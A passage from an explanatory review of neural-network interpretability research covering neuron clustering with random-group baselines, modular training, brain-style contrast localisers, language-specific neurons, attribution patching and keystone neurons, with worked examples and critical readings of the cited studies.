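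**Image score** measures whether one image can excite the whole group. The researchers generate an image that maximises the sum of the absolute values of the neurons' activations, taken before the network replaces negative values with zero. Suppose each of two fur neurons can reach 10. An image full of fur might bring both to 10, for a score of 20, whereas an image generated for a fur neuron and a wheel neuron might bring each to only 7, for a score of 14.

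The score has two weaknesses. Because it uses absolute values, an image that strongly suppresses a neuron counts as much as one that excites it. It also doesn't adjust for how strongly each neuron can respond on its own, so a group of neurons with unusually large activations could score well without having anything in common.

**Output entropy** uses the same generated image, but looks at what the network makes of it. The network gives each class a probability, p_c, and the entropy is

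H = −Σ p_c ln p_c, summed over all classes

With ten classes, the entropy is 2.30 if the network gives all of them equal probability, and 0.54 if it gives one class 90 per cent and divides the rest equally among the others. Low entropy suggests that the group is associated with a particular class.

The image score measures a group's coherence in terms of input features, while class range and entropy measure its coherence in terms of classes. A group can have one kind of coherence without the other. Lange and colleagues similarly found little match between upstream and downstream groups.

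### Nineteen random groups

An accuracy drop of 6 points means little on its own, because removing many neurons usually does more damage than removing a few, and some layers matter more than others. Hod and colleagues therefore compared every group with a random-group baseline of 19 sets of neurons, each the same size as the group and chosen at random from the same layer.

They found the groups by spectral clustering, with 16 clusters for the smaller networks and 32 for those trained on ImageNet. If a cluster spanned several layers, they treated its neurons in each layer as a separate group. They left out groups with only one neuron and groups that contained a whole layer, because these left nothing to compare. They divided each network in four ways, using edges based on either weights or activations, and clustering either the whole network at once or each layer separately.

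The next step is to rank each group against its 19 random counterparts and convert the rank into a number p between 0 and 1. With 20 possible ranks, p is (rank − 0.5)/20, so first place gives 0.025 and last place gives 0.975. The Fisher statistic combines the results for all n groups in the network:

F = −(1/n) Σ ln p_i

A group ranked first adds 3.69 to the sum, one ranked tenth adds 0.74 and one ranked last adds 0.03. If the clustering were no better than picking neurons at random, all 20 ranks would be equally likely and the average would be 0.98. The highest possible average is 3.69, which a network gets if all its groups rank first.

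The logarithm gives high ranks much more influence than low ones. If half the groups were more important than every random group and half were less important than all of them, the Fisher statistic would still be 1.86, far above chance. Hod and colleagues accept this because they want to detect whether the clustering has found some specialised groups.

To measure how the typical group compares, they also calculated an effect measure, which is the average over all groups of

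2x / (x + μ)

where x is the group's own measurement and μ is the average for its random groups. A group that matches its random groups scores 1, one with twice their average scores 1.33, and no group can score above 2. The simpler ratio x/μ would be impossible to calculate if ablating the random groups cost no accuracy at all.

### How the two can disagree

Suppose a network has ten groups, and ablating a random group lowers accuracy by 2 points on average. Three of the ten each reduce it by 6 points when ablated, more than any of their random counterparts. The other seven each reduce it by only 1 point and rank 15th out of 20.

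| | Accuracy drop | Rank | −ln p | 2x/(x + μ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of three groups | 6 | 1st | 3.69 | 1.50 |
| Each of seven groups | 1 | 15th | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Average of all ten | 2.5 | | 1.33 | 0.92 |

The Fisher statistic of 1.33 is above 0.98 because three groups ranked first, which would rarely happen by chance. The effect measure of 0.92 is below 1 because most groups matter less than random ones. Hod and colleagues count such a result as positive because the clustering found some groups worth examining.

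The example also shows a flaw in the effect measure. Ablating one of these groups lowers performance by 2.5 points on average, compared with 2 points for random groups, yet the effect measure is below 1. The formula compresses large values, so a drop far above the random average raises the measure less than a drop equally far below it lowers the measure. Even random groups would usually average less than 1. If half of them cause a 4-point drop when ablated and the other half cause none, the mean drop is 2 points, and their own average effect is (1.33 + 0)/2, or 0.67. An effect below 1 is therefore not enough to show that the clustered groups are less important or coherent than random ones.

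### What the groups turned out to be

Hod and colleagues tested small networks trained on handwritten digits, a 13-layer VGG convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, and three existing ImageNet classifiers. For each design except the ImageNet ones, they trained five networks and averaged the results. These are the Fisher statistics for clustering the whole network at once, with effect measures in brackets. For entropy, an effect below 1 indicates more coherence.

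| Network | Edges | Accuracy drop | Class range | Image score | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | Weights | 2.13 (1.12) | 0.91 (0.70) | 1.32 (1.00) | 0.92 (1.11) |
| | Activations | 1.46 (0.88) | 1.00 (0.65) | 1.34 (1.02) | 1.15 (1.00) |
| Convolutional, digits | Weights | 1.29 (0.84) | 0.84 (0.53) | 1.10 (1.00) | 0.93 (1.03) |
| | Activations | 1.73 (1.08) | 0.70 (0.54) | 1.09 (0.93) | 0.90 (1.03) |
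| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Weights | 1.50 (0.68) | 2.12 (0.41) | 1.46 (0.87) | 0.99 (1.12) |
| | Activations | 1.40 (0.93) | 0.97 (0.68) | 2.34 (1.33) | 1.08 (0.95) |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | Weights | 2.54 (1.21) | 0.49 (0.79) | 1.72 (1.04) | 1.19 (1.00) |
| | Activations | 1.89 (1.13) | 0.63 (0.86) | 1.82 (1.07) | 1.07 (1.00) |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | Weights | – | – | 1.91 (1.06) | 1.03 (1.00) |
| | Activations | – | – | 1.87 (1.05) | 1.10 (1.00) |
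| ResNet-18, ImageNet | Weights | 1.42 (0.93) | 1.13 (0.96) | – | – |
| | Activations | 1.30 (0.98) | 0.92 (0.98) | – | – |

The evidence for importance is the most consistent. Including the layer-by-layer divisions, the Fisher statistic for accuracy drop was significantly above chance in 19 of 20 cases, after correction for the number of tests. It was highest, at 2.54, when the researchers clustered VGG-16 by its weights. The typical group in that case was also more important than random ones, with an effect of 1.21, which means that ablating it would reduce accuracy by about one and a half times as much as ablating a random group.

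The effect measure for accuracy drop was clearly above 1 in only five of the 20 cases, four of them from VGG-16. For the VGG network trained on CIFAR-10, clustering by weights gave a Fisher statistic of 1.50 but an effect of 0.68, much as in the invented example. Some groups stood out, but apparently fewer than half did. The formula's downward bias makes it hard to say how far the typical group fell short of random ones.

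The groups were also often coherent in terms of input features. The image score was significantly above chance in 15 of 20 cases. The five exceptions included all four divisions of the small convolutional network for digits, so the researchers' claim to have found evidence of coherence "in each network" is too strong. For the ImageNet networks, the advantage was consistent but small. The effect of 1.04 for VGG-16 means that an image excited a group about 9 per cent more strongly than it would excite a random one.

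Coherence by class was mostly absent. Entropy was significant in at most four of 20 cases and class range in two, both from the CIFAR-10 network clustered by weights. The Fisher statistic for class range, 2.12, was the highest for that network's weight-based groups, so a few groups seemed to serve particular classes.

In VGG-16, the Fisher statistic for class range was only 0.49, far below what chance would produce. Ablating its groups did more damage than ablating random neurons, but spread the damage more evenly across classes. This is plausible if the groups detect edges or textures that many kinds of object share, since an image classifier's sub-tasks need not match its class labels.

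Hod and colleagues suggest that groups tended to be less coherent by class than random ones. For the fully connected digit networks, only the effect measure supports this. Their ranks on class range were close to those expected by chance, with Fisher statistics between 0.91 and 1.03, but their effects were between 0.65 and 0.70. The downward bias alone might produce such a gap.

The same research group has summarised its findings with varying degrees of confidence. Casper, Hod and colleagues (2022), in *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, describe the networks as "often highly clusterable and locally specialized". The figures better fit the summary by Filan (2024), who writes in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* that clustering finds important and coherent groups, "although not all groups of neurons found are so".

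### Weights alone

Neither edges based on weights nor edges based on activations consistently produced better groups. For VGG-16, weights produced more important groups than activations did, while for the CIFAR-10 network, activations produced more coherent ones. The researchers had expected weights to do worse, because weights don't directly record how the network behaves on real images. The graph also leaves out the constant that each neuron adds to its sum, which can decide whether the neuron fires. Clustering the whole network at once was no better or worse overall than clustering each layer separately.

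Someone who has a network but not its training data can still search it for groups. To check those groups, measuring the accuracy drop requires labelled test images, but computing the image score requires only the network.

The number of clusters made some difference to the results but did not change the overall pattern. With 8, 12 and 16 clusters, the weight-based groups in the CIFAR-10 network had Fisher statistics for accuracy drop of 1.85, 1.63 and 1.50. The effects were 0.91, 0.74 and 0.68, so the typical group looked worse on this measure with more clusters.

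### Could the groups just be duplicates?

Clustering might only collect neurons that do the same thing. Such a group would be coherent, because near-copies of a neuron respond to the same images. It could also be important. If a layer has six copies of a fur detector, ablating a random group might remove two and leave four that still detect fur, while ablating the whole cluster removes all six. The group would then pass both tests even though it contains only near-copies of one neuron.

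Hod and colleagues give two reasons to think duplication is not the whole explanation. One is that edges based on activations should be better at finding duplicates, yet activation-based groups did not reliably score higher. That is true across all the networks, but not for the CIFAR-10 network, where duplication is most likely because it was trained with dropout, which seems to encourage duplicates. Its image score was 2.34 for activation-based groups and 1.46 for weight-based ones. When the researchers clustered each layer separately, the gap widened to 2.67 versus 1.00.

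Their other reason comes from training the same kind of network without dropout or a penalty on large weights, which should leave fewer duplicates. They report that many of the scores rose. However, the appendix gives identical figures for these networks in its ablation and feature visualisation tables, so at least one table must be wrong. The standard errors for the main scores (0.003 to 0.007) are much closer to those of the image scores for the ordinary networks (0.004 to 0.011) than to those of the accuracy drops (0.030 to 0.066).

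If the figures belong to the image scores, they weaken the argument. Without dropout and the penalty, the scores of activation-based groups would have fallen from 2.34 to 1.48 and from 2.67 to 1.76, and their effects from about 1.35 to about 1.04. The groups would still be more coherent than chance, but duplication would explain much of the coherence in the original networks.

### A screening test

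Hod and colleagues describe their method as a way to screen a network for groups that deserve a closer look. They state that the scores don't identify what a group does, so a researcher would still have to investigate a group that ranked first on both accuracy drop and image score to learn its function. The scores also don't show how groups work together, for example whether a group that detects wheels passes its result to one that detects cars.

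They also acknowledge that importance and coherence may not be reliable signs of specialisation that a person could understand. The study included no test in which people tried to say what each group did without knowing whether its score was high or low. The Machine Interpretability Score for single units was tested in a similar way with new participants. Without such a test for groups, a Fisher statistic of 2.54 is good evidence that the clustering found something that random selection does not, but weaker evidence that a person could understand it.

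Another way to check a group-finding method is to run it on a network whose groups are already known. *Cross-Layer Clustering for Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2026) does this with synthetic models. It splits each layer's weights into small components and links two components if their importance rises and falls together across inputs. Spectral clustering then joins components from different layers into one mechanism. Hod and colleagues, by contrast, divide every cluster by layer before testing it, so their scores can't show whether a sub-task runs through several layers.

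### Training networks to have separate groups

Filan and colleagues trained networks to be more clusterable by choosing the starting weights. They also tried penalising a high n-cut during training, which reduced accuracy only slightly in fully connected networks. Easily separated groups would be more useful if they also specialised, and later work tested whether they do.

*Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) assigns the neurons in a layer to modules and adds a term to the training objective that discourages connections between modules. The paper's clusterability score is the share of a layer's squared weights that lies inside modules. Squaring makes a few large connections between modules count for more than many tiny ones. With four modules of equal size, a layer with no structure scores about 0.25, and a layer whose modules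 are completely separate scores 1.

The training works very well by this measure. Pythia-70m, a small language model, started at 0.24 with four modules, no better than chance, and reached 0.97 after two passes through the fine-tuning data. With eight modules, its score rose from 0.12 to 0.95.

It is less clear what the modules do, and the researchers changed their conclusion between versions of the paper. In February 2025, they reported that the method helped networks learn "different, disjoint, and smaller circuits", as Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024) had reported for the classes of CIFAR-10 in *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability*. By the third version, in July 2025, they concluded that the modules "do not yield the interpretability benefits that were expected". They kept the claim about smaller circuits but no longer found clear specialisation.

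One reason for the change was a better comparison. The earlier version showed that a single module in a digit classifier could nearly recognise certain digits on its own, which looks like specialisation. The July version added a CIFAR-10 network trained without the extra term, and its groups specialised too, so specialisation in the modular network could not be credited to the modular training. A random-group baseline guards against the same mistake, since almost any group of neurons will matter more for some classes than for others.

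The results for language models were mixed. Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned a Gemma model on chemistry questions sorted by topic, but its modules did not specialise in topics, and the modular model performed worse. In their conclusion, they nevertheless describe the benefits as coming without a loss of performance. In GPT-2, they found some specialisation in individual examples. They switched on the four modules in a layer one at a time and counted how many could produce the right answer alone. For a given example, usually only one or two could in the modular model, whereas three or four often could in the ordinary model.

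The February version interpreted a test of this kind in nearly the opposite way. It reported that modular training increased the number of examples that three of the four modules could each handle alone, while the ordinary model had more examples that no module could handle alone. Modules that can replace each other are not specialised, so the two accounts can't both be evidence of specialisation. In the July figures, no single module of the modular GPT-2 was enough for about 80 per cent of examples, so most examples also remain unexplained.

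The claim about smaller circuits is still in the July version. For each class in CIFAR-10, the researchers removed connections one by one, as long as the network could do without them, and counted the remaining parameters. Circuits in the ordinary network had 61 per cent more parameters on average than those in the modular network. Researchers have less to study in a smaller circuit, but it can still be hard to understand.

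Modular training might shrink circuits just by deleting the connections between modules. Golechha and colleagues reply that there are only 1,024 such connections among the network's 271,424 parameters, or about 0.4 per cent. That number looks wrong, because a layer that joins 64 neurons to 64 others has 4,096 connections, and with four equal modules 1,024 of them lie inside modules and 3,072 between modules. Those 3,072 would still be only 1.1 per cent of the network, but they should be compared with the size of the circuits instead. If a circuit needed only 10,000 parameters, 3,072 connections would be a large part of it.

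Separating modules also limits the network, because four separate modules of 16 neurons have far less room for overlapping features than one layer of 64. Each feature's direction can draw on only 16 neurons. Golechha and colleagues present this as an advantage, because a sparse autoencoder would have fewer possible directions to search, but they also note that modularity makes a network less expressive.

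They suggest that their clusterability measure may work at the wrong level of detail, and that future work should detect sub-tasks automatically instead of specifying them beforehand. The results of Hod and colleagues are consistent with this. If groups in image classifiers respond to shared features but rarely serve just one class, testing modules class by class could miss their functions.

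## Finding groups by contrasting tasks or languages

Clustering methods divide a network into groups first, and researchers then have to work out what each group does. Even Yu and colleagues, who sorted texts along with neurons, had to name their modules afterwards. Other methods start from the function. The researcher chooses a skill or a language, compares inputs that involve it with inputs that don't, and keeps the neurons that respond differently. The group therefore has a label from the start, but the label's accuracy depends on how well the inputs isolate the chosen skill or language.

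### A localiser from brain imaging

Neuroscientists find a person's language areas by scanning the brain while the person reads sentences and lists of made-up words. The areas that respond more to the sentences count as the language network. This procedure is called a functional localiser. *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) applied it to language models using the neuroscientists' materials.

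A language model passes a long list of numbers from layer to layer, and each layer adds something to it. AlKhamissi and colleagues treated every number in this list, at the output of every layer, as a unit. A model with 32 layers and a list of 4,096 numbers has 131,072 units. They gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words, then ranked the units by Welch's t:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

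Here m₁ and m₂ are a unit's mean activations in the two conditions, s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of texts. The top 1 per cent of units form the model's "language network".

Suppose a unit averages 3 on sentences and 1 on non-words, with a standard deviation of 4 on both. Its t is the difference between the means divided by the standard error of that difference, 2/0.365, or about 5.5. When both conditions have n texts, t equals d-prime times √(n/2), so ranking units by t gives the same order as ranking them by d-prime.

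Ablating even the top-ranked 0.125 per cent of units clearly lowered the scores of ten models on three language benchmarks, while ablating the same number of random units had little effect. With the top 1 per cent ablated, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" by repeating "fool", but it could still finish the sentence after a random ablation of the same size. The top-ranked units also responded more to new sentences than to scrambled words, arithmetic or computer code.

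This is good evidence that the units matter for language. It is weaker evidence that the models have a separate language system, because the ablated models could no longer do any task given in words. By contrast, people with damage confined to the brain's language areas can often still do arithmetic.

### Ten stories are not many

AlKhamissi and colleagues also tried the localisers for two other brain networks. The multiple demand network is active during hard problems, so its localiser contrasts hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic. The theory of mind network is active when people think about what others believe. Its localiser contrasts ten stories in which someone holds a false belief with ten in which a photograph or map is out of date. Only three of the ten models showed the expected damage for the multiple demand network, and only four for the theory of mind network.

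The small number of stories could be part of the problem. With ten stories per condition, the unit in the example above would have a t of about 1.1, and a unit with no preference would still have a t above 2.55 about one time in 100. A rule that keeps the top 1 per cent of units always returns that many, even if no unit has a real preference, so many of those units may be responding to chance differences in wording.

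*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) tested the two localisers on 11 language models and five models that also handle images. Ablating the top 1 per cent of units did not do significantly more damage than ablating random units or the least active ones. On one maths benchmark, ablating the least active units did more damage. On all three theory of mind benchmarks, ablating the units from the arithmetic localiser did more damage than ablating those from the theory of mind localiser. The twenty stories in the theory of mind localiser are a poor way to find neurons specialised for reasoning about beliefs, though the models may still have such neurons.

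The 2026 follow-up from the same laboratory, *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, trained a model so that units placed near each other on an imaginary sheet respond similarly. Its language units were far more selective (d-prime 1.39) than its multiple demand units (0.54) or theory of mind units (0.15). If activations follow a bell curve, a unit with a d-prime of 0.15 responds more strongly to a false-belief story than to a false-photograph story 54 per cent of the time.

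The paper's causal tests cover visual groups. Suppressing the top 10 per cent of face units in the part of the model that processes images reduced face recognition almost to zero and left the recognition of bodies, scenes and objects largely intact. The face units had a d-prime of only 0.36, so units with a modest preference can still have an important role. But the face result doesn't show that the theory of mind units have one.

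A localiser can also be much narrower. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) contrasted grammatical and ungrammatical sentences for 67 features of English syntax in seven models. They found that different kinds of agreement, such as subject-verb agreement, recruit many of the same units. The earlier version, *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), reports that the key results also held with 0.5 or 5 per cent of units instead of 1.

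### Entropy across languages

In *Language-Specific Neurons*, Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024) compared several languages at once to find neurons that fire often in one language and seldom in the others. For each neuron and each language k, they measured p_k, the share of the language's tokens on which the neuron's activation is above zero. They divided each p_k by the sum of the neuron's p_k values over all languages to get shares q_k that add up to 1. The score, called language activation probability entropy, is the entropy of these shares, −Σ q_k ln q_k.

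Suppose a neuron fires on 60 per cent of French tokens, 2 per cent of Chinese tokens and 2 per cent of Indonesian tokens. These rates add up to 0.64, and dividing each by the sum gives shares of 0.938, 0.031 and 0.031. The entropy of these shares, using natural logarithms, is 0.28 nats. A neuron that fired equally often in all three languages would have the maximum entropy, ln 3, or 1.10 nats.

Tang and colleagues kept the 1 per cent of neurons with the lowest entropy. Entropy alone would also select a neuron that hardly ever fires, because rates of 0.006, 0.0002 and 0.0002 give the same entropy of 0.28. They therefore also required a neuron's rate in at least one language to be among the top 5 per cent of all rates. In the LLaMA-2 model with 70 billion parameters, the cutoff was 0.515, so the French neuron would qualify.

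A neuron can qualify for two languages at once. Tang and colleagues used seven languages, for which the maximum entropy is 1.95, and a neuron that fires equally often in two of them and never in the rest scores only 0.69. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that such neurons count as specific to each of their languages. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the counts for the seven languages add up to 34,527 but cover only about 23,000 distinct neurons, so the average "language-specific" neuron belonged to about 1.5 languages.

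To test the neurons, Tang and colleagues set them to zero and had GPT-4 grade the model's answers from 1 to 10. These are some of the results for the same model:

| Neurons set to zero | Chinese answers | French answers | Spanish answers | Japanese answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 4.19 | 3.51 | 2.86 |
| Random | 4.18 | 4.22 | 3.35 | 2.99 |
| Chinese | 2.46 | 3.56 | 2.96 | 2.31 |
| French | 3.69 | 2.50 | 2.29 | 2.76 |
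| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.57 | 2.01 | 2.56 |
| Japanese | 3.21 | 3.69 | 3.07 | 1.84 |

Answers in each language worsen most when its own neurons are removed, but French answers worsen almost as much when the Spanish neurons are removed. Raising the Indonesian neurons to their usual level for Indonesian text also steered the model towards Indonesian, increasing the share of Indonesian questions it answered in Indonesian from 40 to 99 per cent. Later experiments, however, cast doubt on whether models need the neurons that this score selects.

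The cut-offs strongly affect the result, since a rule that keeps the lowest 1 per cent fixes the number of language neurons in advance. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) keeps between 1 and 5 per cent. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) applies the score to programming languages and calls it "highly dependent on hyperparameter thresholds".

It is also unclear whether the neurons detect languages at all. Hindi text, for example, differs from English text in its alphabet as well as its words and grammar. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) rewrote sentences in the Latin alphabet and selected the neurons again. For languages that normally use another script, the Jaccard overlap between the old and new sets was typically below 0.3, and the new sets shared almost no neurons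 with the English sets. Shuffling the word order changed the sets much less, and the overlap often stayed above 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts.

The overlap between the sets for the two scripts peaked at around 0.3 in the middle layers, which means that two sets of equal size would share 46 per cent of their members. Verma and colleagues call the sets nearly disjoint, which is too strong for those layers. Still, much of what the entropy score finds depends on the script. This may be why about a quarter of the Chinese and Japanese neurons in the earlier study were the same, since the two languages share many characters.

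### Multiplying a change by a gradient

Localisers and entropy-based methods select neurons by how they respond, and researchers then have to test whether those neurons affect the output. Attribution patching uses an estimate of that effect to select neurons.

The exact way to measure a neuron's effect is activation patching. The researcher runs the model on one prompt, replaces the neuron's activation with its value from a slightly different prompt, and records how the prediction changes. This takes a separate run for every neuron, and a large language model has millions. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once:

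attribution = (z_original − z_alternative) × ∂L/∂z

Here z is the neuron's activation on each prompt, and L measures how strongly the model prefers the original prompt's right answer to the alternative prompt's. The derivative, or gradient, is the change in L per unit change in z. One backward pass, the calculation used in training, gives the gradients for all neurons.

The prompts "The keys on the table" and "The key on the table" call for "are" and "is". If a neuron's activation is 5 on the first and 1 on the second, and its gradient is 0.3, its attribution is (5 − 1) × 0.3 = 1.2. Another neuron might react just as strongly to the plural but have a gradient of zero because nothing later in the network uses its signal to choose the verb. Its attribution would be zero, although a localiser would rank it highly.

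The estimate assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the change in activation. If the first neuron's effect levels off once its activation has changed by 1, the true effect is 0.3 instead of 1.2. *AtP* (2024) describes cases in which the method misses important components, for example because large positive and negative effects cancel out. The errors may be concentrated in a few components. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) traces 80 per cent of the error in GPT-2 to four components.

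### Forty-six tasks in four domains

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) uses attribution patching for the broadest comparison of this kind. It covers 46 tasks in four domains, each corresponding to a network in the human brain: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consists of pairs of prompts with a small difference that changes the answer, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". The researchers tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters and used only pairs for which the model got both answers right.

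Each task's set contained the 0.1 per cent of neurons with the highest attributions, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. The Jaccard overlap between two tasks' sets averaged 12.9 per cent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent for tasks in different domains. Same-domain overlap was higher in all six models. When a clustering algorithm sorted the tasks into four groups by overlap alone, the groups largely matched the domains, with an agreement of 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

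In the ablation experiment, Han and colleagues tested each set of neurons on other tasks. For example, to see whether the addition neurons matter for logic, they ran a logic prompt but replaced the addition neurons' activations with those from the alternative logic prompt. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains.

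| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy drop within domain | Accuracy drop in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| All pairs of tasks | 46 | 12.9% | 3.0% | 25.9 | 2.5 |

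Formal reasoning supplies 190 of the 290 pairs of tasks within a domain, so it dominates the average drop of 25.9 points. If each domain counted equally, the average would be 19.1 points. The result is weakest for social reasoning, where the drop of 7.9 points was not significantly larger than the drop in other domains (p = 0.074).

The size of the drops also depends on the kind of ablation. Giving neurons their values from the alternative prompt pushes the model towards the wrong answer, whereas setting them to their average or to zero only removes information. Han and colleagues compared the three in one model, Qwen2.5-32B:

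| Accuracy drop within domain | Values from the alternative prompt | Average values | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

With the two gentler methods, the drops in other domains were at most 1.3 points, so the separation remains. But this model can do most physical and social tasks almost as well without the neurons. The headline figure measures how much the neurons can disrupt a model, which is more than the model loses when they are removed.

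### How separate is 3 per cent?

Han and colleagues describe the neurons for different domains as largely distinct, but an overlap of 3.0 per cent is far more than random sets would have. Suppose a model has two million neurons and each task keeps 2,000. Two random sets would share about two neurons, a Jaccard overlap of 0.05 per cent. An overlap of 3.0 per cent means about 117 shared neurons, roughly 60 times as many.

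Random sets drawn from the whole network are an easy baseline to beat, because the reasoning neurons are concentrated in the middle and later layers. But even if all of them lay in the same tenth of the network, chance would produce an overlap of only 0.5 per cent. Tasks from different domains therefore share many more neurons than expected by chance, and tasks from the same domain share even more.

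By the same arithmetic, an overlap of 12.9 per cent means that two typical tasks in the same domain share about 457 of their top 2,000 neurons, so more than three quarters of each task's top neurons are not among the other's. The "formal reasoning neurons" are therefore a set of partly overlapping groups, and any list of them depends on which tasks are chosen.

The contrast between domains is sharpest among the very highest attributions:

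| Neurons kept per task | Overlap within domain | Overlap across domains | Ratio | Overlap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 5.4 | 0.03% |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 | 0.05% |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 | 0.5% |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 1.4 | 2.6% |

Han and colleagues note that larger sets overlap more by chance, which lowers the ratio. This explains little of the fall, because subtracting the chance overlap from the last row raises the ratio only from 1.4 to 1.5. Most of the fall must come from neurons with lower attributions being used in several domains. Ablation gave a similar result in Qwen2.5-32B, where ablating 5 per cent of neurons reduced accuracy by 43.0 points within a domain and by 16.6 points in other domains. The difference between domains is statistically significant at every cut-off, but the choice of cut-off affects whether the domains look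 like four separate systems or one system with specialised parts.

### Is it only the wording?

Tasks in the same domain use similar words. Physical tasks mention objects and materials, and social tasks mention people and feelings, so the overlap might reflect vocabulary instead of reasoning. Han and colleagues checked this in two ways.

They measured how similar the prompts of different tasks are, using four methods that range from counting shared words to comparing sentence embeddings. Clustering the tasks by these similarities matched the four domains much less well than clustering by neurons, with agreement between 0.04 and 0.39 for the prompt similarities and 0.78 for the neurons. Belonging to the same domain still predicted neuron overlap after accounting for each kind of similarity, but the effect was only 0.14 with the sentence embeddings, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 with the other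 three methods. Sentence meaning therefore seems to account for a good part of the pattern, though not all of it.

The other check repeated the analysis on the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters and can do the language tasks but not the rest. It got both prompts of a pair right 77 per cent of the time for language and between 3 and 9 per cent in the other domains. Those lower scores are below the 25 per cent expected from guessing because GPT-2 tended to prefer the same answer for both prompts. Its overlap was 2.67 times as high within domains as across them. Without the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.57 and was only borderline significant (p = 0.05).

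Han and colleagues conclude that the separation depends on a model being able to solve the tasks. GPT-2's weaker effect fits that explanation, but GPT-2 is also at least 190 times smaller than the other models and much older, and either difference could matter. Comparing a large model with one of its own early training checkpoints would avoid both differences. Han and colleagues also describe GPT-2's effect as an order of magnitude weaker than any large model's, but their figures don't support this. GPT-2's standardised effect size was 0.37, and the large models' were at least 0.68.

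Neither check removes the influence of the choice of tasks. Five of the eight language tasks test some form of agreement, which Kryvosheieva and colleagues had found to recruit shared units. Less similar language tasks might overlap less. Similarly, eight of the formal tasks are four kinds of arithmetic problem, each presented once in symbols and once in words. Tasks in different domains can also resemble each other. Seven physical tasks and three social ones use the same layout, with two worked examples followed by a new case, which could be one reason why physical reasoning has the highest overlap with other domains.

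The comparison with the brain is also looser than the title suggests. Han and colleagues acknowledge that many of the tasks have never been tested in a brain scanner, so they assigned those tasks to brain networks based on what is known about similar ones.

### What a contrast leaves out

AlKhamissi and colleagues found that a model could do nothing without its language units, whereas Han and colleagues found that disrupting language neurons lowered accuracy in other domains by less than half a point. The studies differ in the units they examined, how many they ablated and how they ablated them, but also in the contrasts they used. Comparing sentences with non-words selects units involved in almost any use of meaningful text. Comparing "the keys" with "the key" cancels out nearly everything the two prompts have in common and leaves the neurons that determine the verb's form. Both groups are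 labelled "language", but it would be a mistake to expect them to contain the same neurons.

Researchers who divide tasks differently have found less separation. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) compared tasks about the rules of language, such as grammar, with tasks that use language for something else, such as reasoning. According to the review *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), the mechanisms for grammar-like tasks transferred better to other grammar-like tasks than to the second group, but did not form a single language network. Han and colleagues reply that the second group combines several kinds of reasoning that the brain handles separately.

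Some skills that seem different may also depend on each other. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) applies localisers to theory of mind and to pragmatic reasoning (working out what a speaker intends beyond the literal words), and reports evidence that models integrate the two. It also notes that theory of mind may not be a single ability. If so, a contrast based on false beliefs would find only part of it.

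Contrasting two conditions misses neurons that are equally active in both, even important ones. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, searched for such neurons by keeping those among the most active on each of four prompts, which covered general knowledge, maths, code and a multilingual task. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct they found 90, or 0.0072 per cent of the total. Setting these to zero reduced accuracy to 0 on all four benchmarks, while zeroing the same number of random neurons made little difference. Across the models they tested, repeating the search with new sets of prompts gave mostly the same neurons, with an average IoU between 0.74 and 0.97.

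These "keystone" neurons have large activations that vary little between prompts. A localiser would rank them low because the difference between conditions is small, and attribution patching would usually do the same because it multiplies the gradient by that difference. The experiment by Han and colleagues would also tend to miss them, since replacing an activation with a nearly identical one changes almost nothing. Every domain could therefore rely on the same few neurons even when damage across domains is low.

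## Whether selectivity predicts what a network needs

The keystone neurons show that a network can depend on units that hardly distinguish one task from another. A unit can also respond selectively to a class without the network using it to recognise that class. Channel 17 responds mainly to dogs, but later layers might give its signal almost no weight, or use it mainly to rule out cars. Researchers have tested since at least 2018 whether networks use selective units to recognise what those units respond to, and their answers depend on how they measured selectivity, how many units they removed at once and what they counted as damage.

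### Removing selective units one at a time

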